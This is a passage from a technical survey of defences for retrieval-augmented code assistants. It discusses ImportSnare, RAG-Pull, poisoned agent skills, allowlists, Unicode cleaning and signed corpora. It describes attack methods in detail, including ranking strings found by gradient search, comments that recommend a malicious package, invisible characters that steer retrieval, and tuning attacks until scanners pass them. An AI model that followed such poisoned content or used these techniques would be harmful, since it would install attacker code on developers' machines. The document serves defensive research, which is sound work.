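|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running program | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | Language model as judge | 94% | 86% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed nearly every insecure program. On RiskyPy, they caught most insecure programs, but only because they flagged almost everything. RiskyPy's tasks were selected because their solutions set off an analyser, so the high detection rate there is weak evidence of how analysers perform on ordinary code. On BaxBench, the analysers flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones.

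Sending an analyser's alerts back to the model can still help. Lunghi and colleagues stopped the model when an alert appeared, removed the flagged line and added the alert to the prompt. On RiskyPy, this raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, using 1.7 times as many output tokens. Asking the model to criticise its own work without an analyser raised the share to 63.5% but used 18 times the tokens. Neither method significantly improved the two Qwen2.5 models.

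The alerts also broke working programs. On BaxBench, the task required the server to accept connections from outside, and a Semgrep rule warned against this. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. CodeGuarder relies on models following security advice over a retrieved example, but here they followed such advice over the developer's own instructions.

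No published study seems to report an analyser's detection and false positive rates on Lin and colleagues' or Gadey and colleagues' poisoned entries, or on code generated from them. CodeGuarder's tests used a pattern-based detector to score generated code, not to block insecure programs. The closest study is *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), which compared Bandit with human reviewers on 100 Python programs from an assistant whose retriever an attacker had tampered with. Bandit agreed with the reviewers much less than a language-model judge did, particularly on vulnerable programs.

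An adaptive attacker would probably lower the detection rates further. Semgrep and Bandit are free to download, so the attacker can scan snippets first and publish only those that raise no alert. The attacker cannot be sure that the assistant's finished code will also pass, but can use an open model to generate test programs from each snippet and scan those.

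## Checking package names and invisible characters: ImportSnare and RAG-Pull

A simple program can look for signs of some poisoning attacks. If a poisoned document makes the assistant import an attacker's package, the package's name appears in the finished code, where the host can check it against a list. A program can also use a list to look for the invisible characters that some attacks use to distort retrieval, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a limited number of them. Researchers have tested few of these checks against poisoned corpora, but much of what each one catches can be deduced.

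### How ImportSnare gets a package recommended

Developers download packages of reusable code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) poisoned documentation so that an assistant would replace a well-known package with one the attacker controls. In one example, a request for a chart produces code that imports matplotlib_safe instead of the real plotting library, matplotlib. The code fails with a missing-module error, and the developer fixes it by installing the attacker's package, whose code then runs on the developer's computer. The attacker can wait to upload the package until assistants start to recommend it.

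The attacker adds two pieces of text to genuine code examples. The first, a string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a line, moves the example up the retriever's ranking. A gradient search on a local embedding model finds the string that makes the example most similar, on average, to a collection of likely requests. The second is a comment next to the import statement that recommends the attacker's package as safer or more reliable. Language models write several versions of the comment in eight languages, and the attacker keeps the one that makes a small local model most likely to write the package's name.

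Ye and colleagues tested 21 package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript on six large models, using requests that the attacker had not seen. They counted a success only if an import statement named the attacker's package. For matplotlib_safe, success ranged from 3% on GPT-4 Turbo to 68% on GPT-4o-mini. Only 12 of the 126 combinations of package and model exceeded 50%, nine of them in Rust, although the paper's abstract gives success rates of over 50% for popular libraries. The highest rate was 96%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a package that had already appeared in real attacks. Misspelled names had low success rates because models tend to correct them. Two models imported a package with "malware" in its name for about half of the requests. All six models are now old, and there seems to be no published retest on current ones.

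The main attack on matplotlib poisoned 0.15% of the corpus, or roughly 45% of the documents that mention matplotlib. This is a rough estimate based on rounded figures from another test, in which Ye and colleagues equate 0.01% of the corpus with 3% of those documents. On average, seven of the ten documents retrieved in the main attack were poisoned. Ye and colleagues also report that the attack can succeed at 0.01%, but success on DeepSeek-v3 only starts to rise at that level, and it reached only 27% in the main attack.

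Ye and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind in 2025, but in a demonstration they got GitHub Copilot to recommend a malicious package by altering a reference file.

### Looking for the attack in the text

Ye and colleagues tested a defence that used DeepSeek-v3 to look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved documents, the full prompt or the finished answer. They call it partially effective. Checking the full prompt worked but was resource-intensive, while checking only the answer took fewer resources but was less accurate. They report no false positive rate. They also decided against banning meaningless strings, because code manuals often contain them. Such a ban would not stop the whole attack anyway, since a plain comment recommending matplotlib_safe, without any ranking string, still succeeded in 19% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

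Removing comments, as suggested earlier for DrainCode, would also delete the recommendation, but an attacker could respond by putting the import itself into the example code. Analysers that look for insecure code help little. Bandit and two code-quality tools found no significant difference between programs generated from poisoned and clean corpora, because the danger is in the package rather than the line that imports it.

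Scanners do little better when the recommendation is in an agent skill. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, wrote skills that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B use the attacker's package in 62% to 100% of requests, depending on the set of requests. Of eight skill scanners, two flagged the skills as malicious, one rated them low risk and five found nothing. The researchers then used the two scanners' reasons for flagging the skills to guide the attack's search. Afterwards, one of the two found no issues and the other lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. Evading the scanners reduced the attack's success from 90% to 66% on the 7-billion-parameter model used for this test.

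Liu, Hsu and colleagues also found that the attack never succeeded when they removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily. It still worked with light disguises, such as splitting the name into parts. Searching the corpus for unknown names can therefore miss some poisoned entries, but the finished code must contain the real name to import the attacker's package.

### One import and five checks

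The table applies five checks to two attacks. In the first, the assistant recommends a newly uploaded package, matplotlib_safe. In the second, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious new release of the real matplotlib.

| Check | New package matplotlib_safe | Malicious release of matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| The package exists in the registry | Misses it | Misses it |
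| Approved list of names | Catches it | Misses it |
| Fixed versions with recorded hashes | Catches it if the installer refuses unrecorded packages | Catches it unless the team has recorded that release |
| Age and publisher | Catches it until the package is old enough | Catches it only if the rule covers the age of each release |
| Confirmation before installation | Depends on what the developer sees | Probably misses it |

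The check for existence is weak because anyone can upload a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Churilov (2026) collected almost 200,000 answers from five recent models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in them did not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a model to suggest it again, without poisoning anything. About 1% of the invented names appeared in a registry within six months, one of them as a package containing malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had been used for malware in the past.

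An **approved list** allows only packages that someone has accepted, rather than any package that exists. Every success Ye and colleagues counted involved importing a package that no sensible list would include, so a strictly enforced list would have reduced their success rate to zero. They discussed such a list but did not test it, so its burden on developers is unknown. They worry that it would make projects depend even more heavily on a few popular packages. Models already tend to favour such packages. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-v3 to complete an import of a machine-learning package 100 times, it chose the same one every time.

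A Python package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program imports sklearn, but the package to install is called scikit-learn. Churilov first classed 1,394 package mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 as invented, then corrected the count because 189 of them were correct import names of real packages. A checker that ignored the difference would raise the same false alarms. A checker needs a table linking import names to approved packages, and it should never install a package just because its name matches the import.

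An approved list does not stop the hijacked release, because its name is correct, but **fixed versions with recorded hashes** do. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The team records the version and hash of every package it uses, including those its packages depend on, and the installer rejects anything different. This blocks both a new malicious release and a file swapped in under an old version number. It would also stop a poisoned document from steering the assistant to an old release of matplotlib with a known flaw.

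But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the team recorded. If the release was already malicious when the team recorded it, it will still pass the check. An agent that can edit the record can also add matplotlib_safe with a correct hash, so a person or a separate system should approve every change to the record. This approval also delays security updates.

A rule on **age and publisher** might reject packages less than 90 days old, or those whose publisher has no other packages. It works against attackers who poison documents before uploading the package, because the package is still new when the first victims try to install it. A patient attacker can upload a harmless version, wait 90 days and then add the malware, so the rule should also check the age of each release. Delaying new releases by even a few days gives other people time to notice a hijacked one, but it also holds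 back urgent fixes. The publisher check fails if the attacker has taken over a trusted account.

**Confirmation** by the developer is the weakest check if the prompt shows only the package name. In the attack that Ye and colleagues describe, the developer already installs the package by hand, and the attacker chooses a name that looks reassuring. A better prompt would show that matplotlib_safe is not on the approved list, is three days old and comes from a publisher with no connection to matplotlib.

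A coding model may avoid proposing an invented package even when a request names it, which adds some protection. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a model received ten requests that named invented packages. It proposed only one under its exact name, and a detector caught that one. But in three other cases it proposed a similar suspicious name. The requests also came without documentation recommending the package, which an ImportSnare attack would include.

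Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well recorded hashes, age rules or confirmation stop packages that a poisoned assistant recommends. Where the checks run matters as much as which ones a team chooses. A developer may copy the code, install its packages outside the assistant and accidentally bypass a check inside it. An internal registry that serves only approved files covers installations both inside and outside the assistant. The check also has to run before installation, because some packages run code as they install.

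### How RAG-Pull steers the retriever

Some characters take up no space on the page, so screens may not show them and developers can miss them. An embedding model may still process them, which changes the numbers it assigns to a text. *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) used 382 such characters to move malicious code up the ranking. A search program tries different characters in different positions and keeps the combinations that bring the embeddings of the request and the malicious code closer together. The program needs to query the embedding model but doesn't need access to its parameters.

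The attacker can alter the corpus entry, the user's request or both. Altering the request requires some control over it, for instance through a website that rewrites people's prompts. The table shows results for four of the six malicious snippets tested, with the retriever returning three snippets for each request. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests for which the retriever returned the malicious snippet, and the second is the share for which the finished code also contained it.

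| Malicious code | Only the request altered | Only the corpus entry altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads and runs a script (Python) | 14%; 6% | 12%; 1% | 100%; 51% |
| Downloads and runs a script (Java) | 99.6%; 3% | 0%; 0% | 100%; 26% |
| Command injection (Python) | 40%; 19% | 14%; 6% | 100%; 32% |
| SQL injection (Python) | 2%; 1% | 2%; 0% | 100%; 45% |

The attack rarely worked when the attacker could only poison the corpus, as the middle column shows. Stambolic and colleagues explain that changing one entry leaves the request just as close to all the harmless entries as before, while changing the request moves it away from all of them. The paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 99.44%, but the highest in its results is 98.44%, with both the request and the entry altered and only one snippet retrieved. The prompts also told the model to trust the retrieved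 code, which probably made it copy more.

The malicious code in these tests often had little to do with the request. In a separate Java test, each vulnerable snippet was a slightly changed version of a secure one. The retriever ranked the secure version higher for about 80% of clean requests. After the attacker added invisible characters equal to 20% of the text, it ranked the vulnerable version higher in about 80% of cases. Hidden characters may be unnecessary when a snippet matches the request well, since those of Gadey and colleagues ranked high without them.

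### Removing and normalising characters

Stambolic and colleagues recommend removing invisible characters before the text reaches the model, but did not measure the effect. Part of the effect can be deduced. If the filter removes every character the attacker inserted, it restores the original text, and the retriever returns what it would have returned without the insertions. The host has to clean requests as well as corpus entries, because the attack is much stronger when the request is altered. Cleaning does not remove the malicious snippet itself, which can still rank well without the invisible characters.

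A cleaning program can combine three operations:

- **Deletion** removes characters with no visible form, such as zero-width spaces.
- **Compatibility normalisation**, known as NFKC, replaces variants of a character with a standard form, such as full-width Latin letters with ordinary ones. It leaves zero-width spaces in place.
- **Look-alike replacement** changes, for example, a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word to the Latin letter. NFKC does not do this either.

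Tests outside code retrieval show that the success of cleaning depends heavily on which characters are involved. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, cleaning restored 97% of documents exactly after an attacker had inserted zero-width characters. Look-alike characters were harder to remove cleanly. Unicode's full list removed 98% of the substituted characters but changed 15% of clean documents, while a table of 47 pairs removed 62% and changed 3%. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a narrow filter designed without knowledge of the Unicode attacks used in the test lowered the score for those attacks from 34.9 to 23.7. A broad filter lowered it to 1.5, but its author knew which families of attack to expect.

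Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner in many ordinary words, several Indian scripts use joiners to select the form of a letter, and some emoji also depend on joiners. Arabic and Hebrew text may contain marks that control its direction. NFKC can also change meaning, since it turns 10² into 102. The broad filter in *Antares-Smaug* also removes separate accent marks after Latin letters, which would damage Yoruba, where some accented letters have no single-character form. A program that replaces look-alikes can limit the harm by changing Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones, which leaves ordinary Russian unchanged.

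A code assistant can apply different rules to different parts of a file. Variable names and commands rarely need invisible characters, so the host can remove them there or reject the entry. In comments and text strings, it can keep joiners between letters of a script that uses them. An attacker could still hide joiners in a Persian comment, but would have far fewer characters and positions to choose from. No one seems to have tested whether RAG-Pull would still work under these rules.

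The host should also keep a record of what it removes. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text and treating invisible characters near code as a warning sign. This could reveal a poisoned entry that would otherwise stay in the corpus after its hidden characters were removed. Invisible characters can also carry instructions for the model, so the host needs to clean the prompt as well as the search index. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that models were more likely to follow such instructions when they had tools to decode them. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports that cleaning web pages and Unicode made models less likely to follow hidden instructions, but warns that it may make the retriever miss some relevant text.

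### Why names are easier to check than logic

A program can check a package name just by comparing two strings. The surrounding code cannot affect the result, however persuasive its comments are. The defender can also list the allowed packages and reject all others, which blocks even malicious packages that no one has seen before.

There is no such list for insecure logic. The altered log-file function from the previous section uses only standard operations, and its safety depends on where the file name comes from and what other checks the program makes. No program can decide for every possible piece of code whether it behaves securely, so analysers must approximate.

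An attacker blocked by a list of approved packages can put the malicious behaviour directly in the code instead. The RAG-Pull snippet that downloads and runs a script needs no third-party package. Bandit gave the Python version its lowest severity rating, and the Java analyser FindSecBugs reported nothing even when the model had copied the snippet word for word. A host could add a rule against this pattern, or block the program's network access during testing. Neither measure would stop a function that uses only approved packages but omits a security check.

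## Signing retrieved code and what a signature proves

The recorded hashes that protect packages can also protect the entries in a retrieval corpus, and a digital signature adds evidence of who published them. Together they stop an attacker who alters someone else's corpus, but they don't help if the publisher signs a poisoned entry along with the rest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested a correctly signed but poisoned collection of documents on a small offline assistant. The collection passed every check, and the model went from answering 30 test questions correctly to answering none of them correctly.

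### Hashes and signatures

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same value. A developer who has the right hash can therefore download the file from any website and check that it is the right one.

But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and distributes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. To cover many files, the publisher lists their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

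A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It identifies the publisher only if the host has the right public key and nobody has stolen the private one. It does not show that the code is safe or that the signer read it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* warns users, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, the company scans and tests a skill before signing it, so the signature shows users that they have the version NVIDIA reviewed.

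### From a signed repository to a signed fragment

A publisher signs whole files, but a retriever may return a single function. The manifest has no hash for that function, so the host cannot check it without fetching the whole file. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard for signing retrieval corpora that covers origin, version, expiry and revocation together. The design below combines existing techniques, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole on code.

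1. The publisher lists every file's path and hash in a manifest, adds a version number and an expiry date, and signs it.
2. The indexer, the program that builds the searchable corpus, checks the signature and every file's hash.
3. The indexer splits the files into fragments with a fixed program and fixed settings. For each fragment, it records the text's hash, the file it came from, its position there and the hash of the signed manifest.
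4. The indexer combines these records into a hash tree and signs the top of the tree with its own key.

Suppose there are four records with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. If *H* is the hash function, the indexer computes

*a* = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *b* = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*a*, *b*),

and signs only the root. To check the third fragment, the host computes *h*₃ itself, combines it with *h*₄ to get *b*, and combines *a* with *b* to get the root. It needs only *h*₄, *a* and the signed root, and never has to see the other fragments. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the corpus size. For the 12,138 entries in Gadey and colleagues' poisoned corpus, a proof takes at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

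*MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses such a tree to sign pieces of audio recordings. Each piece's hash also covers the recording's identifier and the piece's position, so nobody can pass off a genuine piece as part of another recording. Code needs the same protection because an attacker could otherwise take a deliberately vulnerable function from a project's test folder and present it, with a valid proof, as part of the project's login code.

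A host that stores the whole corpus can use a plain signed list of hashes instead of the tree, which takes less than 400 kilobytes for 12,138 entries. The tree is more useful when a remote service stores the corpus and the host checks each result.

In this design, the host trusts the indexer to split the files honestly. Anyone can check the split by downloading the signed originals, repeating it and comparing the hashes. The publisher could instead split the files and sign the tree, but it would then need a separate tree for each way that assistants split code.

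### Checks at ingestion and at retrieval

Checking only the signature and hashes at ingestion is not enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested their device on nine document packs that it should have refused. A basic check, which trusted a signature from any key the device knew, accepted six, including an outdated pack, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. A stricter check rejected all nine by also requiring an unrevoked key, a higher version number than the installed pack's, a future expiry date and a matching embedding model. Each check took about 4.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 single-board computer.

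For code, the version number matters because an attacker could otherwise resend a genuine, correctly signed snapshot from before a security fix. Checking for revoked keys is easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version tried every key it knew when verifying the signature, but checked only the key named in the manifest for revocation. An attacker with a revoked key could sign a manifest that named the current key and pass both checks.

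The host checks again at retrieval because someone may have altered the stored corpus since ingestion. It hashes the returned fragment and its record, computes the path to the root, and confirms that the root belongs to the current version. It must do this before removing comments or invisible characters, since removing them would change the hash. If the check fails, the host leaves the fragment out of the prompt.

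When a publisher changes a file, the indexer verifies the new manifest, splits the file again and updates the tree. Replacing one of 12,138 fragments means recomputing about 14 hashes above it and signing the new root. The old fragment's hash path no longer produces the current root, so the host rejects the fragment even if a cache returns it. But text already in a running session's prompt stays there until the host removes it.

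Revoking a key is harder, because the host has to decide what to do with everything the key has already signed. If an attacker stole the key in March, the entries from February are still genuine, but the attacker can put a February date on a new entry. A transparency log, which is a public record that people can add to but can't delete from unnoticed, helps to tell them apart by showing which signatures existed before the theft. Without a log, the safe choice is to drop everything signed with the key until the publisher signs it again. The host can use the fragment records to find all the affected entries.

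### Embeddings that do not match the text

Some publishers ship embeddings with the text so that users don't have to compute them. The signature then covers both, but it does not prove that the embeddings were computed from the text. A dishonest publisher can pair a harmless-looking document with embeddings that make the retriever return it for unrelated questions.

In a follow-up, *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested hosts that recompute each embedding and compare it with the one supplied. Different hardware produces slightly different embeddings, so the host must tolerate small differences. A tolerance of 2.6 degrees between the two embeddings let an attacker displace the correct top result for 17% or 25% of questions, depending on the embedding model. Lower-precision arithmetic requires a tolerance of about 25 degrees, which let one added document with a misleading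 embedding cut the share of questions a small model answered correctly from 75% to 39%.

The host has to recompute an embedding to check it, so the simplest remedy is to keep its own result and discard the publisher's. Computing embeddings for 950 passages took 29 minutes on the Raspberry Pi, but an ordinary server would need far less time. Keyword search avoids the problem if the host builds its word index from the verified text.

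### What publishers already sign

Long-lived private keys are a burden for volunteers, who have to store them safely and tell everyone when they replace one. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to identities instead. A developer or an automated build logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor, which publishers can watch for signatures someone else made in their name.

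A signature can also cover a statement about how a file was produced. in-toto is a format for such statements, for example "this build system made this file from this version of the source code". The SLSA framework specifies what a statement about a build should contain and how well the build system must resist tampering. The JavaScript registry npm uses Sigstore to sign SLSA statements, according to a Sigstore project document.

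The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) extended this approach to AI models. Its format uses one signature to cover a manifest of file hashes (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA uses the same format to sign the instructions, scripts and reference files in agent skills. By default, verification fails if someone has added an unsigned file to the skill. Users can choose to ignore unsigned files, but an attacker could then add instructions without invalidating the signature.

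Adoption of signing is uneven. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million Sigstore signatures within 13 months of the service's public release in 2021. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compared five package registries and found that 43% of the sampled npm packages and 40% of those on PyPI had at least one release with a Sigstore signature. Only 5.9% of releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central had one, although Maven Central requires an older kind of signature on every file. The samples include only packages that release regularly, so the shares among all packages are probably lower. Signing is also newer for skills, and in March 2026 *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a Sigstore-like system for skill registries as future work.

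### An altered copy under another name

The table shows what signatures do against three attackers from earlier sections. A host may accept any valid signature, or only one tied to the key or identity of the publisher it intended to use.

| Attacker | Any valid signature accepted | Original publisher's signature required |
|---|---|---|
| Republishes an altered copy of a corpus | Misses it if the attacker signs the copy | Catches it |
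| Contributes an entry that the publisher accepts and signs | Misses it | Misses it |
| Changes the answers of an approved service | Misses it if the attacker can sign | Misses it if the service signs its own answers |

The snippets in DrainCode's altered copy no longer match the original manifest, and the attacker cannot sign a new manifest with the original publisher's key. The attacker can still produce a mathematically valid signature with their own key, so the host must know in advance whose signature to expect. The defence also works only if the original publisher signed the corpus. For a corpus drawn from thousands of projects, the operator needs a list of expected signers and a rule for projects that sign nothing.

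Requiring exactly the same signing identity for every release would cause many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro found that the full signing identity changed between successive releases in 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Most changes were harmless, since the certificate often names the branch or version tag of the source code. An indexer should therefore compare the repository and build workflow but allow the tag to change.

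The attacker may also steal the publisher's access. On 31 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's account. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in the package manager pnpm that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. In a set of npm malware reports, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with. The rule flagged 17 malicious releases in a smaller set of reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence.

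Waiting a day before accepting any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in those reconstructed attacks. An indexer could wait too, but it might gain less, because a code example with one missing check could go unnoticed for much longer than package malware, which is often found quickly.

### A poisoned entry that the publisher signs

If maintainers accept a flawed function from the attacker in CodePoisonRAG, their next signature covers it along with the rest of the code. The function then passes verification because the hashes match, the key is correct and the fragment's proof leads to the signed root.

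Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran an equivalent test on question answering. They chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly from a collection of 950 passages. For each question, they added five short passages asserting a wrong answer, then signed the new collection with the publisher's key. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave another answer to one. Filtering by retrieval score stopped none of the 14 planted answers, and checking that the retrieved text supported the answer stopped one. The added passages equalled 16% of the original collection, far more than the 0.7% in CodePoisonRAG, and they followed templates that a careful curator might notice.

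The xz backdoor shows that a release signed by a trusted maintainer may still contain malicious code. xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in early 2024. The signatures on those releases were genuine. An engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins had slowed.

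Part of the xz attack was in a build script included in the release archives but not in the public source repository. A signed SLSA statement, checked against the repository, might have exposed the difference. But the attacker also had write access to the repository and could have put the script there. A retrieval corpus is easier to attack in this way, since the attacker in CodePoisonRAG only needs to get one function accepted and doesn't need permission to publish releases.

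Requiring more than one signature would help only if the additional signers review the code. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's follow-up describes a scheme in which several editors must sign any change to an existing entry, but one key is enough to add a new entry. CodePoisonRAG adds new entries, so a corpus that used this scheme would need to require several signatures for additions too.

The follow-up also tested automatic review of updates. A language model used to detect contradictions between new and existing text did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.18, because it classified a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A simpler search for near-copies with small edits reached an AUC of 0.998. This result supports searching for corpus entries that differ only by a missing check, although the researchers tested the search on prose, and complete rewording defeats it.

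Provenance becomes more useful after someone discovers a poisoned entry. The operator can trace the entry to a file and version, find the contributor in the project's history, and remove that person's other entries from the corpus. Code that developers have already generated from any of these entries still needs a separate review.

### A service that signs its own answers

The document service in *Persistent Billable State* sends answers to a host. If the service signs each answer, the host can detect padding added in transit, because an attacker cannot sign the padded version without the service's private key. If the attacker controls the service itself, the service signs the padded answers and the host accepts them.

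Signing a tool's description does not solve this either. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that programs using the Model Context Protocol do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, and *ETDI* (2025) proposes authenticated definitions as a fix. This check would catch the altered descriptions in Zhou and colleagues' attack if the attacker changed them after approval. It would not catch the padding, because that arrives in the tool's results, which change from call to call.

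A documentation service could instead publish a signed snapshot and return only fragments that belong to it. The attacker could then no longer invent text, but could still return long, genuine fragments that have nothing to do with the question, each with a valid proof. So the host would still need limits on prompt growth and spending. Live services, such as a search of open bug reports, have no fixed snapshot to sign.

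Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested signatures on the tools themselves. They wrote 59 signed tool releases, 52 of which contained hidden code that leaks data. All 59 passed the signature check and worked as advertised. When the host relied only on signatures and a fixed publisher key, protected data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs, although in six of those the agent itself had forwarded the data. When each call instead ran in a fresh copy of the tool, given only the data its destination was allowed to receive, they detected no leaks in 153 runs. This isolation protects secrets, but it would not shorten a padded answer or repair insecure code.

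*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes treating a signed skill as unverified until someone has tested its behaviour, and asking a person to approve every irreversible action until then. Requiring approval might stop a skill from deleting files, but it would do little against SkillBloat because the extra reports and checks are mostly reversible.

### Provenance as a ranking signal

A retriever can also use provenance to rank entries, so that text from an unknown source appears only when there is no better match. *TrustRAG* (2026), which is unrelated to the filter of the same name, has committees score documents for credibility and combines their scores with relevance. Cryptographic proofs let anyone check that the system used the recorded scores, but not that the committees judged the documents correctly.

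*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests provenance ranking on an agent's stored memories, 360 of which are poisoned (about 1.2% of the collection). The test marks every poisoned memory as untrusted from the start. In a signed corpus, a poisoned entry from a contributor would have a trusted label, so provenance ranking could move it up instead of down.

No published study seems to have tested signatures or provenance ranking on a poisoned code corpus. Because of how signatures work, an altered copy would fail verification, provided that the host checks for the right publisher. The open question is how often maintainers would notice a flawed function before signing it.
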